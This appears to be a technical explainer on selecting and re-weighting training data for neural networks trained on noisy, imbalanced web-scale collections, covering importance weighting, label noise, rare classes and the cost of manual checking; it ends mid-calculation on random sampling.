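# Selecting and re-weighting training examples for deep learning on uncurated web-scale data

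## How selection and weighting change what a network is trained on

Data selection and re-weighting both control what a neural network learns from. Selection, or filtering, determines whether an example is used in training. Re-weighting keeps the example but changes how much it counts. Statisticians have weighted observations for most of a century, but the practice has new importance because developers now train networks on text and images from the web, in quantities too large for anyone to check. These collections contain wrong labels, cover some subjects far more than others, and include much that is irrelevant to the task.

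### What training minimises

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. Given an input such as a photograph or the opening of a sentence, the network computes a prediction, for example a probability for every possible label or next word. The loss is a number that measures how bad the prediction is. For most classifiers and language models, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

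Write $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ for the loss on example $z_i$. With $N$ examples, the standard training objective is the average

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

Training lowers this average by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, and a small step in the opposite direction reduces the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take far too long, so each step uses the average gradient of a new, small random batch of examples (a minibatch). Each minibatch gradient is noisy, but on average it equals the full gradient.

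Every example has the same weight in the average loss, $1/N$, so large groups dominate it. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the multilingual web corpus mC4 contains 2,733 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 1 billion of Swahili. A network can be very bad at Swahili with almost no effect on its average loss over such a corpus.

### One weight per example

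The remedy is to give each example its own factor $w_i \geq 0$:

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

An example's weight multiplies its gradient as well as its loss, so a weight of 2 has the same effect as including the example twice. The best parameters depend only on the relative sizes of the weights. Doubling every weight just doubles the length of each gradient step, so many methods rescale the weights to average one.

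Filtering gives every example a weight of 0 or 1. Setting the proportions of different sources, such as Wikipedia and computer code, gives all examples from one source the same weight. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework for all these methods, gives the formula for converting proportions to weights. If source $k$ should make up a share $\alpha_k$ of the objective and has $n_k$ examples, each of them contributes its loss times $\alpha_k/n_k$ to the total.

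Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* that neither special case, filtering or source-level weighting, contains the other. A filter can discard one web page and keep another from the same source, which a source-level weight cannot do. But only a source-level weight can make books count three times as much as forum posts while keeping both. Setting weights by source is tractable because it replaces billions of decisions with perhaps a dozen, but it raises or lowers the weight of good and bad pages within a source together.

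Filtering and re-weighting also differ in how much computation they need, which the formula does not show. A filtered-out example never passes through the network being trained, whereas a re-weighted one does, at least to compute its loss, even if its weight turns out to be close to zero.

### Good for what?

Methods of this kind start from a large uncurated collection, the pool, and many also use a trusted set. *A Bayesian Approach to Data Point Selection* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the pool may be noisy and unbalanced and does not follow the distribution of the task. The trusted set does follow it, but is small because checking and labelling cost money. Training on the trusted set alone would waste whatever is useful in the pool, and a large network could memorise so few examples. These methods therefore use the trusted set mainly to judge the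 weights, and good weights are those that yield a network with low loss on it. Searching for such weights directly is a bilevel optimisation, one optimisation nested inside another.

"Good data" has a definite meaning only relative to an objective. A page of contract boilerplate may be excellent material for a model that drafts contracts and nearly worthless for one that tutors children in arithmetic. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, therefore define selection relative to an objective, and take the best dataset to be the one that most closely matches the distribution on which the model will be evaluated. They concede that some targets, such as "high-quality text", are vaguer than others, such as "text in Finnish". Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no consensus on what data quality is or whether it includes diversity.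 Xu, Hao and colleagues also tie quality to the model's current state, calling an example high-quality only if using training budget on it improves the target objective from that state. By this definition, the same page can be valuable early in training and useless later, once the network already predicts it well.

### Importance weighting

Once the target is explicit, there is a formula for the weights. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of drawing example $x$ from the pool and $p(x)$ its probability under the target. The aim is a low average loss under $p$, but the available examples come from $q$. Weight each by the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, and the expected loss over the pool becomes

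$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x;\theta)\right]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x;\theta)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big].$$

The $q$'s cancel, leaving the target loss. Examples that are rarer in the pool than in the target get weights above one, and over-represented examples get weights below one. The ratio is called the density ratio, and the method is called importance weighting.

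For example, suppose the pool holds 1,000 examples, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, while the target is half A and half B. Assume also that the pool's examples within each group are typical of the target's. Two candidate networks have the losses below.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool, $q$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of the target, $p$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, $p/q$ | 0.556 | 5 |
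| Mean loss of network 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean loss of network 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The unweighted average loss over the pool is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.20 for network 1 and 1.28 for network 2, so ordinary training favours network 1. With the weights, the average is 0.9 × 0.556 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 5 × 3.0 = 2.0 for network 1 and 1.6 for network 2. These weighted averages equal the networks' losses on the target, so weighted training favours network 2, which does better there.

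The identity holds only if the pool contains every kind of example that the target contains, which *Stratified Learning* (2021) states as the target's support lying inside the pool's. If the pool has no Swahili, for example, no weighting can add it. In practice, nobody knows $p$ and $q$, so the ratio has to be estimated. Kimura and Hino (2024) point out in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that the estimate gets much worse when the two distributions are far apart. They trace the method in machine learning to work by Shimodaira in 2000 on covariate shift, where some inputs are more common in the target than in the pool but the right answer for any given input is the same in both. Under that assumption, a ratio computed from the inputs alone is enough. Wrong labels break the assumption because the pool then pairs the same input with a different answer.

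Large weights also make the estimate noisier. A standard rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the case above, this is about 360, so the weighted average over 1,000 examples is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 360. Keeping all of B and a random 100 examples from A would match the same target mix, but with only 200 examples. As a compromise, Kimura and Hino describe raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half would reduce the ratio between the weights of B and A from nine to one to three to one. The estimate is then less noisy, but it no longer equals the target loss on average.

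Besides mismatched proportions, another reason to weight sources unequally is that some are more reliable than others. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weights for linear regression. If the random error in the labels of source $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, the best weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$, which follows from a theorem Aitken published in 1935. A source whose errors are typically twice as large should therefore get a quarter of the weight. For neural networks, the paper offers a less exact method, which derives weights from an upper bound on the error.

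### Weighting an example or drawing it more often

The software can also change how often it draws each example and leave the loss unchanged. If it draws example $i$ with probability $s_i$, the expected gradient is $\sum_i s_i\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$. If it draws uniformly and weights each example's loss by $w_i$, the expected gradient is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$. The two are equal when $w_i=N s_i$, so drawing an example twice as often has the same effect on the expected gradient as doubling its weight. Developers of multilingual models commonly draw each language with probability proportional to the size of its data raised to the power $1/\tau$. A larger "temperature" $\tau$ makes the probabilities more equal. The model mT5 used $\tau=3.33$, which reduces the ratio of English to Swahili from 2,733:1 to about 11:1.

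Weighting and sampling can be equal on average and still differ in any one step. If minibatches of eight are drawn uniformly from the two-group pool, 43% contain no example from B, and in the rest each B example counts nine times as much as an A example. If half the draws come from B, fewer than one minibatch in two hundred lacks it, and all examples count the same. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the gradient is noisier with weighting, and they measured the difference on a translation model trained on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient's size between minibatches was 2.25 with weights and 0.62 with sampling. Sampling also reduced the loss on held-out text faster, though at high temperatures the network began to overfit the small Romanian set, which was repeated many times. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting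 sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) likewise concludes that resampling is more stable.

Newer results suggest the opposite. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Without changing this mix, they doubled the weight of the mathematics loss. Accuracy rose from 27.67% to 38.59% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 31.40% to 32.27% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Only the MMLU gain is small enough to be due to chance. They attribute the results to the sampling rate setting both how much of a source the network sees and how strongly that source affects each update, when the best values for the two may differ. Sampling more mathematics from a fixed budget of tokens also means sampling less of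 everything else. Moreover, weights and sampling rates match exactly only for plain gradient descent, and most large models use optimisers that rescale the gradient.

These findings are compatible because a weight ratio of two adds little noise, while a ratio in the hundreds adds a lot. It is probably best to weight the loss for small corrections and change the sampling rates for large ones, while tracking how often data from a small source repeats.

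Weighting also has a limited effect when a network is large enough to fit every training example perfectly, because the same perfect fit is optimal under any positive weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on cats and dogs with class weights as lopsided as 256 to 1. The weights changed the predictions strongly at first, but had no detectable effect after enough passes through the data. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment with the same outcome. In a simplified model of training, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that weights change how soon the network learns each distinction but not the end point. This matters less for language models, which usually go through their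 data only a few times. It also doesn't apply to weights of exactly zero, because they remove examples from training and the network never fits them.

### Before training or during it

Offline methods fix the weights before the main training run. A developer filters the pool, or uses a small proxy model to find good proportions for the sources, and then trains on the result as on any other dataset. Online methods revise the weights during training, using the current state of the network. *DataFlex* supports both, and either kind of method can filter, mix or re-weight.

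A dataset selected offline is easy to share, and the computation used to build it is spread over every model trained on it, but the selection cannot respond to what a particular network has already learned. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* argues for the online approach because offline pipelines must be rerun whenever the model or task changes, and hard filtering reduces diversity. Its online method, ADAPT, keeps all the examples and adjusts their weights during training. It did better than offline selection and mixing with the same number of arithmetic operations. Matching computation matters because an online method that rescores its data often may owe its advantage to the extra queries to the model rather than to a better signal, as Xu, Hao and colleagues warn.

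The signals that set the weights vary widely in how much computation they need. Counts, such as the size of a class or a source, and fixed rules about length or repetition need the least. A separate model can score each document, for example by its resemblance to a reference collection. Other methods get the signal from the network being trained or from a smaller substitute. They may use its loss on an example, or its gradient, which indicates whether a training step on that example would also lower the loss on the trusted set. A few methods use second derivatives, which capture how examples interact and need the most computation.

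## What wrong labels, rare classes and irrelevant examples do to a network

Weights are worth computing only if equal treatment of all examples does damage. Wrong labels, rare classes and irrelevant examples do different kinds of damage, but one property of the loss explains much of it. A classifier computes a score $s_k$ for every class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$ that sum to one. For a single example, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_k$ is $p_k-1$ if $k$ is the label and $p_k$ if it is not. Now take a group of examples that the network cannot yet tell apart, so that they all get the same prediction. The average derivative over the group is

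$$\frac{\partial \bar{\ell}}{\partial s_k}=p_k-f_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the share of the group's labels that are $k$. Gradient descent therefore moves each probability towards the corresponding share. Until the network finds features that separate the members of the group, its best prediction for each of them is the group's mix of labels.

### Wrong labels

Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class collection are wrong, spread evenly over the nine other classes. Among the photographs of cats, 60% are labelled "cat" and about 4.4% have each of the other labels. A network that recognises cats, but not individual photographs, will give "cat" a probability of about 0.6, so its top answer is right even for the cats with wrong labels. But a cat labelled "truck" still has a loss of 3.1, and the network can lower it by memorising the photograph, which means associating a detail found only in that photograph,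 such as a patch of the background, with "truck".

Large networks can memorise any proportion of wrong labels, so low training loss is no evidence that the labels are right. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A standard image network, trained with the same settings as for the true labels, still reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. It scored 9.8% on new images, about as well as guessing. Training accuracy reached 95.2% on over a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories.

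Networks usually memorise examples late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they fit the exceptions. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) attributes this order to correctly labelled examples dominating the gradient early in training.

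In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured the timing on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They changed some of the labels to random wrong digits and trained a small network for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Wrong labels | Best accuracy on new images | Epoch of the best | Accuracy after 200 epochs | Wrong labels reproduced by then |
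|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% | 96.2% |

With 40% of the labels wrong, the network at epoch 5 still gave the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. It had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 12 and half of them by epoch 20. Its final accuracy on new digits was close to the share of training labels that were correct, roughly what a program would achieve by copying the label of the most similar training image. Stopping at the right time would have avoided nearly all of the damage, but finding that time requires a signal other than the training loss.

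The clean-first order has exceptions. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly earlier than the right ones, and Liu and Lu saw a similar order on MNIST. Their explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient for its own example than a correct one. They used the whole training set for every step, whereas Baygorrea and Gomes used minibatches of 256. This may explain why the MNIST results conflict, although the networks differed too. Large models train on minibatches, so the clean-first order is probably the better guide for them.

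Memorising errors does not always ruin what a network has learned. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums that included errors such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the correct answer is 5485. The models first answered nearly all of the corrupted sums correctly. Later they memorised the errors, yet they still answered new sums almost perfectly. Liu and Lu went further and made 80% of the training answers wrong. Their trained networks answered new sums poorly but still contained the rule. When Liu and Lu broke each hidden unit's parameters into periodic waves and kept only the strongest one, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. A network can store errors in arithmetic as isolated exceptions because an exact rule covers every case. No such rule exists for photographs, and a feature that helps to fit one wrong label also affects the predictions for similar images.

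*Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) shows what such features can look like by mapping the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. For a picture of candles wrongly labelled "lobster", the map spread from the candles to the whole lamp. For a bridge labelled "dock", it left out a characteristic part of the bridge.

### Random and systematic errors

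The pattern of label errors matters as much as their number. If half the examples of each class in a ten-class dataset are mislabeled, and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each wrong label gets about 5.6% of the examples. The correct label, with 50%, is still nine times as common as any of them. If the errors all go to one other class, the correct and wrong labels are tied at 50%, and one more error puts the wrong label ahead. Evenly spread errors make a wrong label more common than the correct one only when more than 90% of the labels are wrong.

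More data helps against random errors because the proportions of the labels vary less in a larger sample, so the right class stands out more reliably. It does not help against systematic errors, because a larger sample only makes the wrong mix of labels more certain. Even labels that are always wrong contain information if the errors are evenly spread. When Baygorrea and Gomes made every MNIST label wrong in this way, the network learned which digit each image was not, and its accuracy on new digits fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

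They also tried systematic errors, relabelling 40% of the images of each digit as the next digit up. After one epoch, the network reproduced 21% of the wrong labels, compared with 0.8% when the same number of errors were evenly spread. It had learned the error as a rule rather than memorising the wrong labels, because it gave the next digit to nearly as large a share of all images of a digit, including correctly labelled ones. Early stopping offers little protection against systematic errors like these.

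*Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) describes three kinds of label noise. Symmetric noise is equally likely to replace the true label with any other class. Asymmetric noise replaces it with a particular similar class, for example "bird" with "plane". In both, every image of a class is equally likely to have a wrong label. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the image itself. Most experiments use the first two kinds because they take only a few lines of code to generate. But according to *A Survey of Dataset Refinement for Problems in Computer Vision Datasets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), instance-dependent noise is much more common in real data, where people easily mistake a cat for a lion but not for a table.

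Networks also memorise human labelling errors more readily than synthetic ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found this by comparing labels from paid annotators with synthetic labels that had the same error rate. Annotators tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images, so images with the same wrong label often have something in common. A method that works on randomly flipped labels may therefore do much worse on real data.

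### How many web labels are wrong

To measure label noise, someone has to check a sample of the labels. People have done this for three widely used image collections whose labels came from the web.

| Collection | Source of the labels | What people checked | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M: 1 million images, 14 classes | Keywords in online sellers' text | 72,409 images, with labels corrected by hand | 38.5% |
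| WebVision: 2.4 million images, 1,000 classes | The search query that found the image | 200 images per class, three people each | about 20% |
| Food-101N: 310,000 images, 101 classes | Names of dishes, on search and review sites | About 60,000 labels, marked right or wrong | 18–20% |

These percentages do not all mean the same thing. In *WebVision Database*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) asked three paid workers whether each WebVision label was correct. The usual error rate of about 20% is the share of images that got no "correct" vote. Only 66% got at least two, so a majority standard would put the error rate at about 34%. In *CleanNet*, Lee, He and colleagues (2017) estimated that 80% of Food-101N labels were right, an error rate of 20%, while Li and Zhu give 18.4%.

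Many of the errors in Clothing1M are systematic. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), who built the collection, found in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* that 62% of the sweater images were labelled "knitwear". A network that learns the sellers' labels perfectly will call most sweaters knitwear. Xiao and colleagues also found that mislabelled hoodies looked alike, and suggest that sellers use different words for similar clothes. Some of these errors are disagreements about where one category ends and another begins.

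Labels that have a sizeable chance of being wrong can still improve a network's accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 47,570 images with corrected labels, and it classified 64.5% of test images correctly. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when they added a million images with noisy labels and repeated the clean images so that the noisy ones would not swamp them. In a separate comparison that started from an already trained network, accuracy was 75.3% when they used the noisy labels as they were and 73.0% when they treated the same images as unlabelled. A method that estimated which labels were wrong, and why, reached 78.2%.

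### Rare classes

Correct labels can also mislead a network if they are very unevenly distributed. WebVision has about 300 images in its smallest categories and over 10,000 in its largest, because some categories generated more search queries and some things are easier to find online. The 2012 ImageNet collection has the same 1,000 categories but no more than 1,300 images in any of them. iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 437,500 photographs of 8,142 species, is more uneven still. *CUE* (2026) gives its range as 2 to 1,000 images per species.

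The equation for the average derivative shows how common classes dominate training. Before training, a network with 1,000 classes gives each a probability of about 0.001 and does not distinguish between images, so the whole collection forms one group. A class with 10,000 of WebVision's 2.4 million images has a label share of about 0.004, which is above 0.001, so training raises its score. A class with 300 images has a share of about 0.00012, which is below 0.001, so training at first lowers its score for every image, including its own. The smaller class also contributes only about 3% as much as the larger one to the gradient of the parameters that all classes share, if the gradients of individual examples are similar in size.

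Later in training the network separates clear cases, but the imbalance still affects its predictions on ambiguous ones. If an image is equally typical of both classes, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives the rare class a probability of 300/10,300, or 2.9%. If the image's features are ten times as typical of the rare class, that probability is still only 3,000/13,000, or 23%. The features have to favour the rare class by more than 33 to 1 before the network should choose it. This preference for the common class is a mistake only if the class proportions in the target differ from those in the pool, and importance weights correct for that difference.

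Scarcity is a separate problem that re-weighting cannot correct. Two photographs of a beetle do not show how it looks from below, in shade or as a larva. Giving them a large weight makes the network fit those two photographs more closely, including their backgrounds, but adds no information about other beetles. Average accuracy can hide these failures, so researchers usually test on equal numbers of images from every class, as *CUE* does. They then report accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training images, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20.

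Most web data aren't sorted into classes, but the concepts in them are just as unevenly represented. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) counted words in captions from LAION-400M, a web collection of images with text. Words for objects, colours and food were generally more frequent than words for mental states and moral judgments. These counts measure what people write in captions, which may differ from what the images show, since people rarely mention obvious details such as a blue sky.

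More data of the same kind will not remove the imbalance, because doubling a collection doubles its common and rare concepts alike. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) tested this on image generators, which often fail when a prompt combines several concepts. Adding images of the same concepts in the same proportions did not make the generators better at combining them. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model for text, images and sound, says that web image data are full of generic portraits and common objects, and that a model uses much of its capacity to memorise the repetition. Its developers chose image data that cover more concepts, but this alone does not show how much the repetition harms a model.

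### Irrelevant examples

Irrelevant examples are of several kinds, with different effects. The most damaging are off-task examples that have a task label anyway. Sanchez, Guis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Classification with Noisy Labels*, give the example of a chair labelled "chihuahua" in a collection of dog breeds. They call this open-set noise, since the right label is not among those available. A chair labelled "table" in a furniture collection can be relabelled, but the chair among the dogs can't be, so the only sensible weight for it is zero. The problem is routine in their own work on recognising actors' faces, where many faces belong to people who are not in the database.

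Other off-task material is correct but mainly wastes computation. For example, a page of football results may teach a model meant to write computer code only a little about dates and tables. A common estimate is that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, or 6 × 10²⁰ operations for one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. If 30% of the text is irrelevant, about 30% of that computation is spent on it, and with a fixed amount of computation the model trains on about 30% less relevant text.

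Some material has no content, such as blank images, garbled characters and the remains of page menus. Arpit and colleagues studied an extreme case by replacing some training images with random pixels while keeping the labels. On clean MNIST, a network with 4,096 units per layer was close to its best accuracy, but with random images in the training set, reaching the best achievable accuracy took a larger network. The time needed to fit the whole training set also grew much faster with the number of examples than it did for real images. A new picture of a seven mostly repeats what the network has already learned about sevens, but the network has to store each random image separately. Arpit and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity lets a network store the junk without disturbing what it has learned from real images, and that a smaller network would be enough without the junk.

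This use of capacity depends on repetition, because a language model that sees a garbled page only once or a few times has little opportunity to memorise it. Training on the page still wastes computation, and experiments that mix junk text into training data test whether it does further harm.

Object detectors need some irrelevant examples in training. A detector examines many regions of an image and decides whether each contains, say, a pedestrian or a car. Nearly all contain neither, and their correct label is "background". Without any of these examples, the detector would report pedestrians everywhere, but most are easy and they far outnumber the objects. Suppose ten of 10,000 regions contain an object. If the detector gives each of the 9,990 background regions a probability of 0.99 of being background, each has a loss of only 0.01, but together they add up to about 100. If it gives the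 correct class a probability of just 0.1 for each of the ten objects, their losses add up to about 23. About four-fifths of the loss then comes from regions the detector already classifies correctly. The term "background data" has spread from object detection to other kinds of training data that are correct but that a network can learn little from.

### A rare class with wrong labels

Wrong labels, rare classes and irrelevant examples often occur together. In WebVision's least accurate category, "lighter, light, igniter, ignitor", 24 of the 200 checked images were correctly labelled, compared with 199 of 200 for tractors. A search for "light" presumably also finds lamps, sunsets and much else, so the category has few useful examples, many off-task images and errors that follow a pattern.

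Even a small share of errors in a common class can outnumber the correct labels of a rare one. For example, a collection might have 1,000 photographs labelled as a common moth and 20 labelled as a rare moth that resembles it. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 (2%) actually show the rare moth. Of the 20 labelled as the rare moth, 15 are right and five show young adults of the common moth, which have paler wings. The collection has 35 photographs of the rare moth, and 20 of them (57%) are labelled as the common moth. A network that learned these proportions exactly would classify the rare moth as the common one, even though 97.5% of all the labels are right.

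Weighting each photograph labelled as the rare moth by 50 to make up for the moth's rarity solves this problem, because the 15 correct labels now count for 750 against 20. But the five wrong labels now count for 250. If the collection has only ten correctly labelled photographs of pale young adults, the network will learn to label pale common moths as rare ones. Reducing the weight of examples with a high loss might suppress those five errors, but the correct photographs of the rare moth are also likely to have a high loss, since the network has seen so few of them. Methods that select by loss therefore face a conflict between favouring low-loss examples to avoid wrong labels and favouring high-loss examples to learn rare classes.

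## Why people cannot check a web-scale dataset by hand

Someone who knows moths could look at the photographs and resolve the cases that can't be settled from a network's loss. Checking about a thousand photographs would take an afternoon. Web collections are far too large to check this way, and hiring more people would remove only some of the obstacles.

### What the pool contains

Most large text collections start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has archived web pages since 2007 and lets anyone download them. Common Crawl reports that its archive holds over 300 billion pages, and Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts the archive's size at about 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes.

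Common Crawl's newest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November 2026. It collected 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), according to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). An uncompressed page averages about 190 kilobytes, most of it code that tells a browser what to display. The text that Common Crawl extracts from the pages takes up about 7% as much space as the full pages when both are compressed.

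Hall notes that a large fraction of the web is spam or junk meant to fool Google's crawler. Most of the text is also not in English. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran an automatic test for English on a random sample of the crawl, and 28% of the tokens passed.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built an unfiltered research pool, the DCLM pool, from all of Common Crawl's data from before 2023. It holds 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, an average of 1,200 tokens per document. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all the text available on the internet.

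Training sets are smaller than this but have grown quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that recent models with downloadable parameters train on 15 to 40 trillion. Held also reports that the data for the latest large training run of Marin, an open project to build language models, started from 152 datasets with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) describes a corpus of that size that the data-curation company DatologyAI built from public sources. The corpus contributed to the 17 trillion tokens used for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters.

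### How long checking would take

A token of English is about 0.75 words, and an adult reads about 250 words a minute. One reading of the DCLM pool would therefore take

$$\frac{240\times10^{12}\times 0.75}{250\times 60}=12\times10^{9}\ \text{hours},$$

or six million working years of 2,000 hours each. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, it would cost $180 billion. Each trillion tokens takes 25,000 working years, so Marin's starting collection would take about 630,000.

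Even if checkers only glanced at each document for ten seconds, they would need 278,000 working years to get through the DCLM pool. A glance is enough to reject a page of garbled characters, but it would miss most factual errors.

Suppose a worker needs five seconds to decide whether an image's label is right, and three workers judge every image, as in the check of WebVision. A billion images then take 15 billion seconds, which is 4.2 million hours or about 2,100 working years. At $15 an hour, each judgement costs about two cents and the whole job $62 million. A large company could afford that, but the check would cover only one set of labels. Choosing the right label from 1,000 categories would take much longer than accepting or rejecting a given one. Web collections are also larger than a billion images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool,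 a collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, for personal data. Three such judgements for each of its images would take 27,000 working years and cost $800 million.

### Obstacles that more staff would not remove

Even careful, well-informed people disagree about which documents are worth training on. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge whether 499 web documents that had already passed simple filters were useful for training a language model. Each document got three yes-or-no judgements. Any two judges agreed 71% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. All three agreed on only 281 documents.

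The bad examples in the instructions were the dial-in details of a prayer line and an advertisement for a radio show about 1980s rock, and the good ones were a noodle recipe and a clumsy article on the pros and cons of buying a travel book. The difference between good and bad can be slight, and another reader could easily take the travel-book article for filler.

Stricter instructions might make people agree more often, but the documents they prefer may not produce a better model. Li and colleagues compared automatic filters by how well they matched the majority human judgement and how well a model performed after training on the documents each one kept. The filter that matched people best ranked a document they judged good above one they judged bad about 82% of the time. Its model scored 28.5% on a set of 22 tasks, where guessing scores zero. Several simpler filters produced models that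 scored above 31%, although the best of them matched people only about 73% of the time. The worst of these simpler filters matched people about equally well.

Li and colleagues suspect that people choose too narrow a range of documents. Their experiment shows that agreement with human judges is a poor guide for choosing a filter. But it used small models and tested filters, so it doesn't show how well a model would do if it were trained on documents that people had picked. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open text corpus, objects to the term "quality filter" because readers may think it refers to what people value in a text, such as how informative it is.

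A document's value also depends on the rest of the training set, so people can't judge it by reading the document alone. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced a third of a web dataset with material from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and other sources widely considered good. The score rose from 23.7% to 25.9% with C4, a lightly filtered web corpus, but fell from 31.1% to 29.9% with their own, much more strictly filtered web data. The differences are small and they did little to measure variation between runs, but the same additions improved the score for all three of the weaker web datasets they tried.

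Whether a document helps or harms training also depends on the size of the model, which an annotator cannot record by marking the document "good" or "bad". When Mohri and colleagues added web documents with shuffled words to a training set, the added documents harmed a model with 15 million parameters, but most amounts of them improved one with 330 million after enough training.

The crawl also keeps changing. In the November crawl, 767.9 million pages, or 35%, had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. The share was 38% in October, according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). At the DCLM pool's average page length, reading November's new pages would take one person 23,000 working years, so keeping up with monthly crawls would take about 276,000 full-time readers.

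Pages can also change or disappear after someone has checked them. CommonPool is a list of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites, so a link that led to a harmless photograph during the check may later lead to something else.

Machine-written text makes checking by hand even harder because software can produce pages faster than people can read them. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 files that websites provide for AI systems to read. A plugin had produced two thirds of them, and a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to manipulate AI systems. These files are a tiny part of the crawl, so they don't show how much of the whole is machine-written, but they are an example of text that takes people little effort to produce and still has to be checked. Fluent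 text with invented facts is especially slow to check because the reader has to look the facts up.

### What a random sample can find

People can measure a common fault by checking a random sample. If a share $p$ of the documents has the fault and people check $n$ of them, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If 200 documents in a sample of 1,000 are spam, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, whether the pool has a million documents or 200 billion. At 900 words per document, reading the sample takes 60 hours.

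Audits of this size can reveal very bad data. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kreutzer and colleagues examined existing multilingual datasets in 2022 and found that many had less than 50% usable text and fifteen had none.

Rare faults are much harder to find. A sample of $n$ documents contains no example of a fault with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a fault in one document in a million, a 95% chance of seeing at least one example requires

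$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})}\approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

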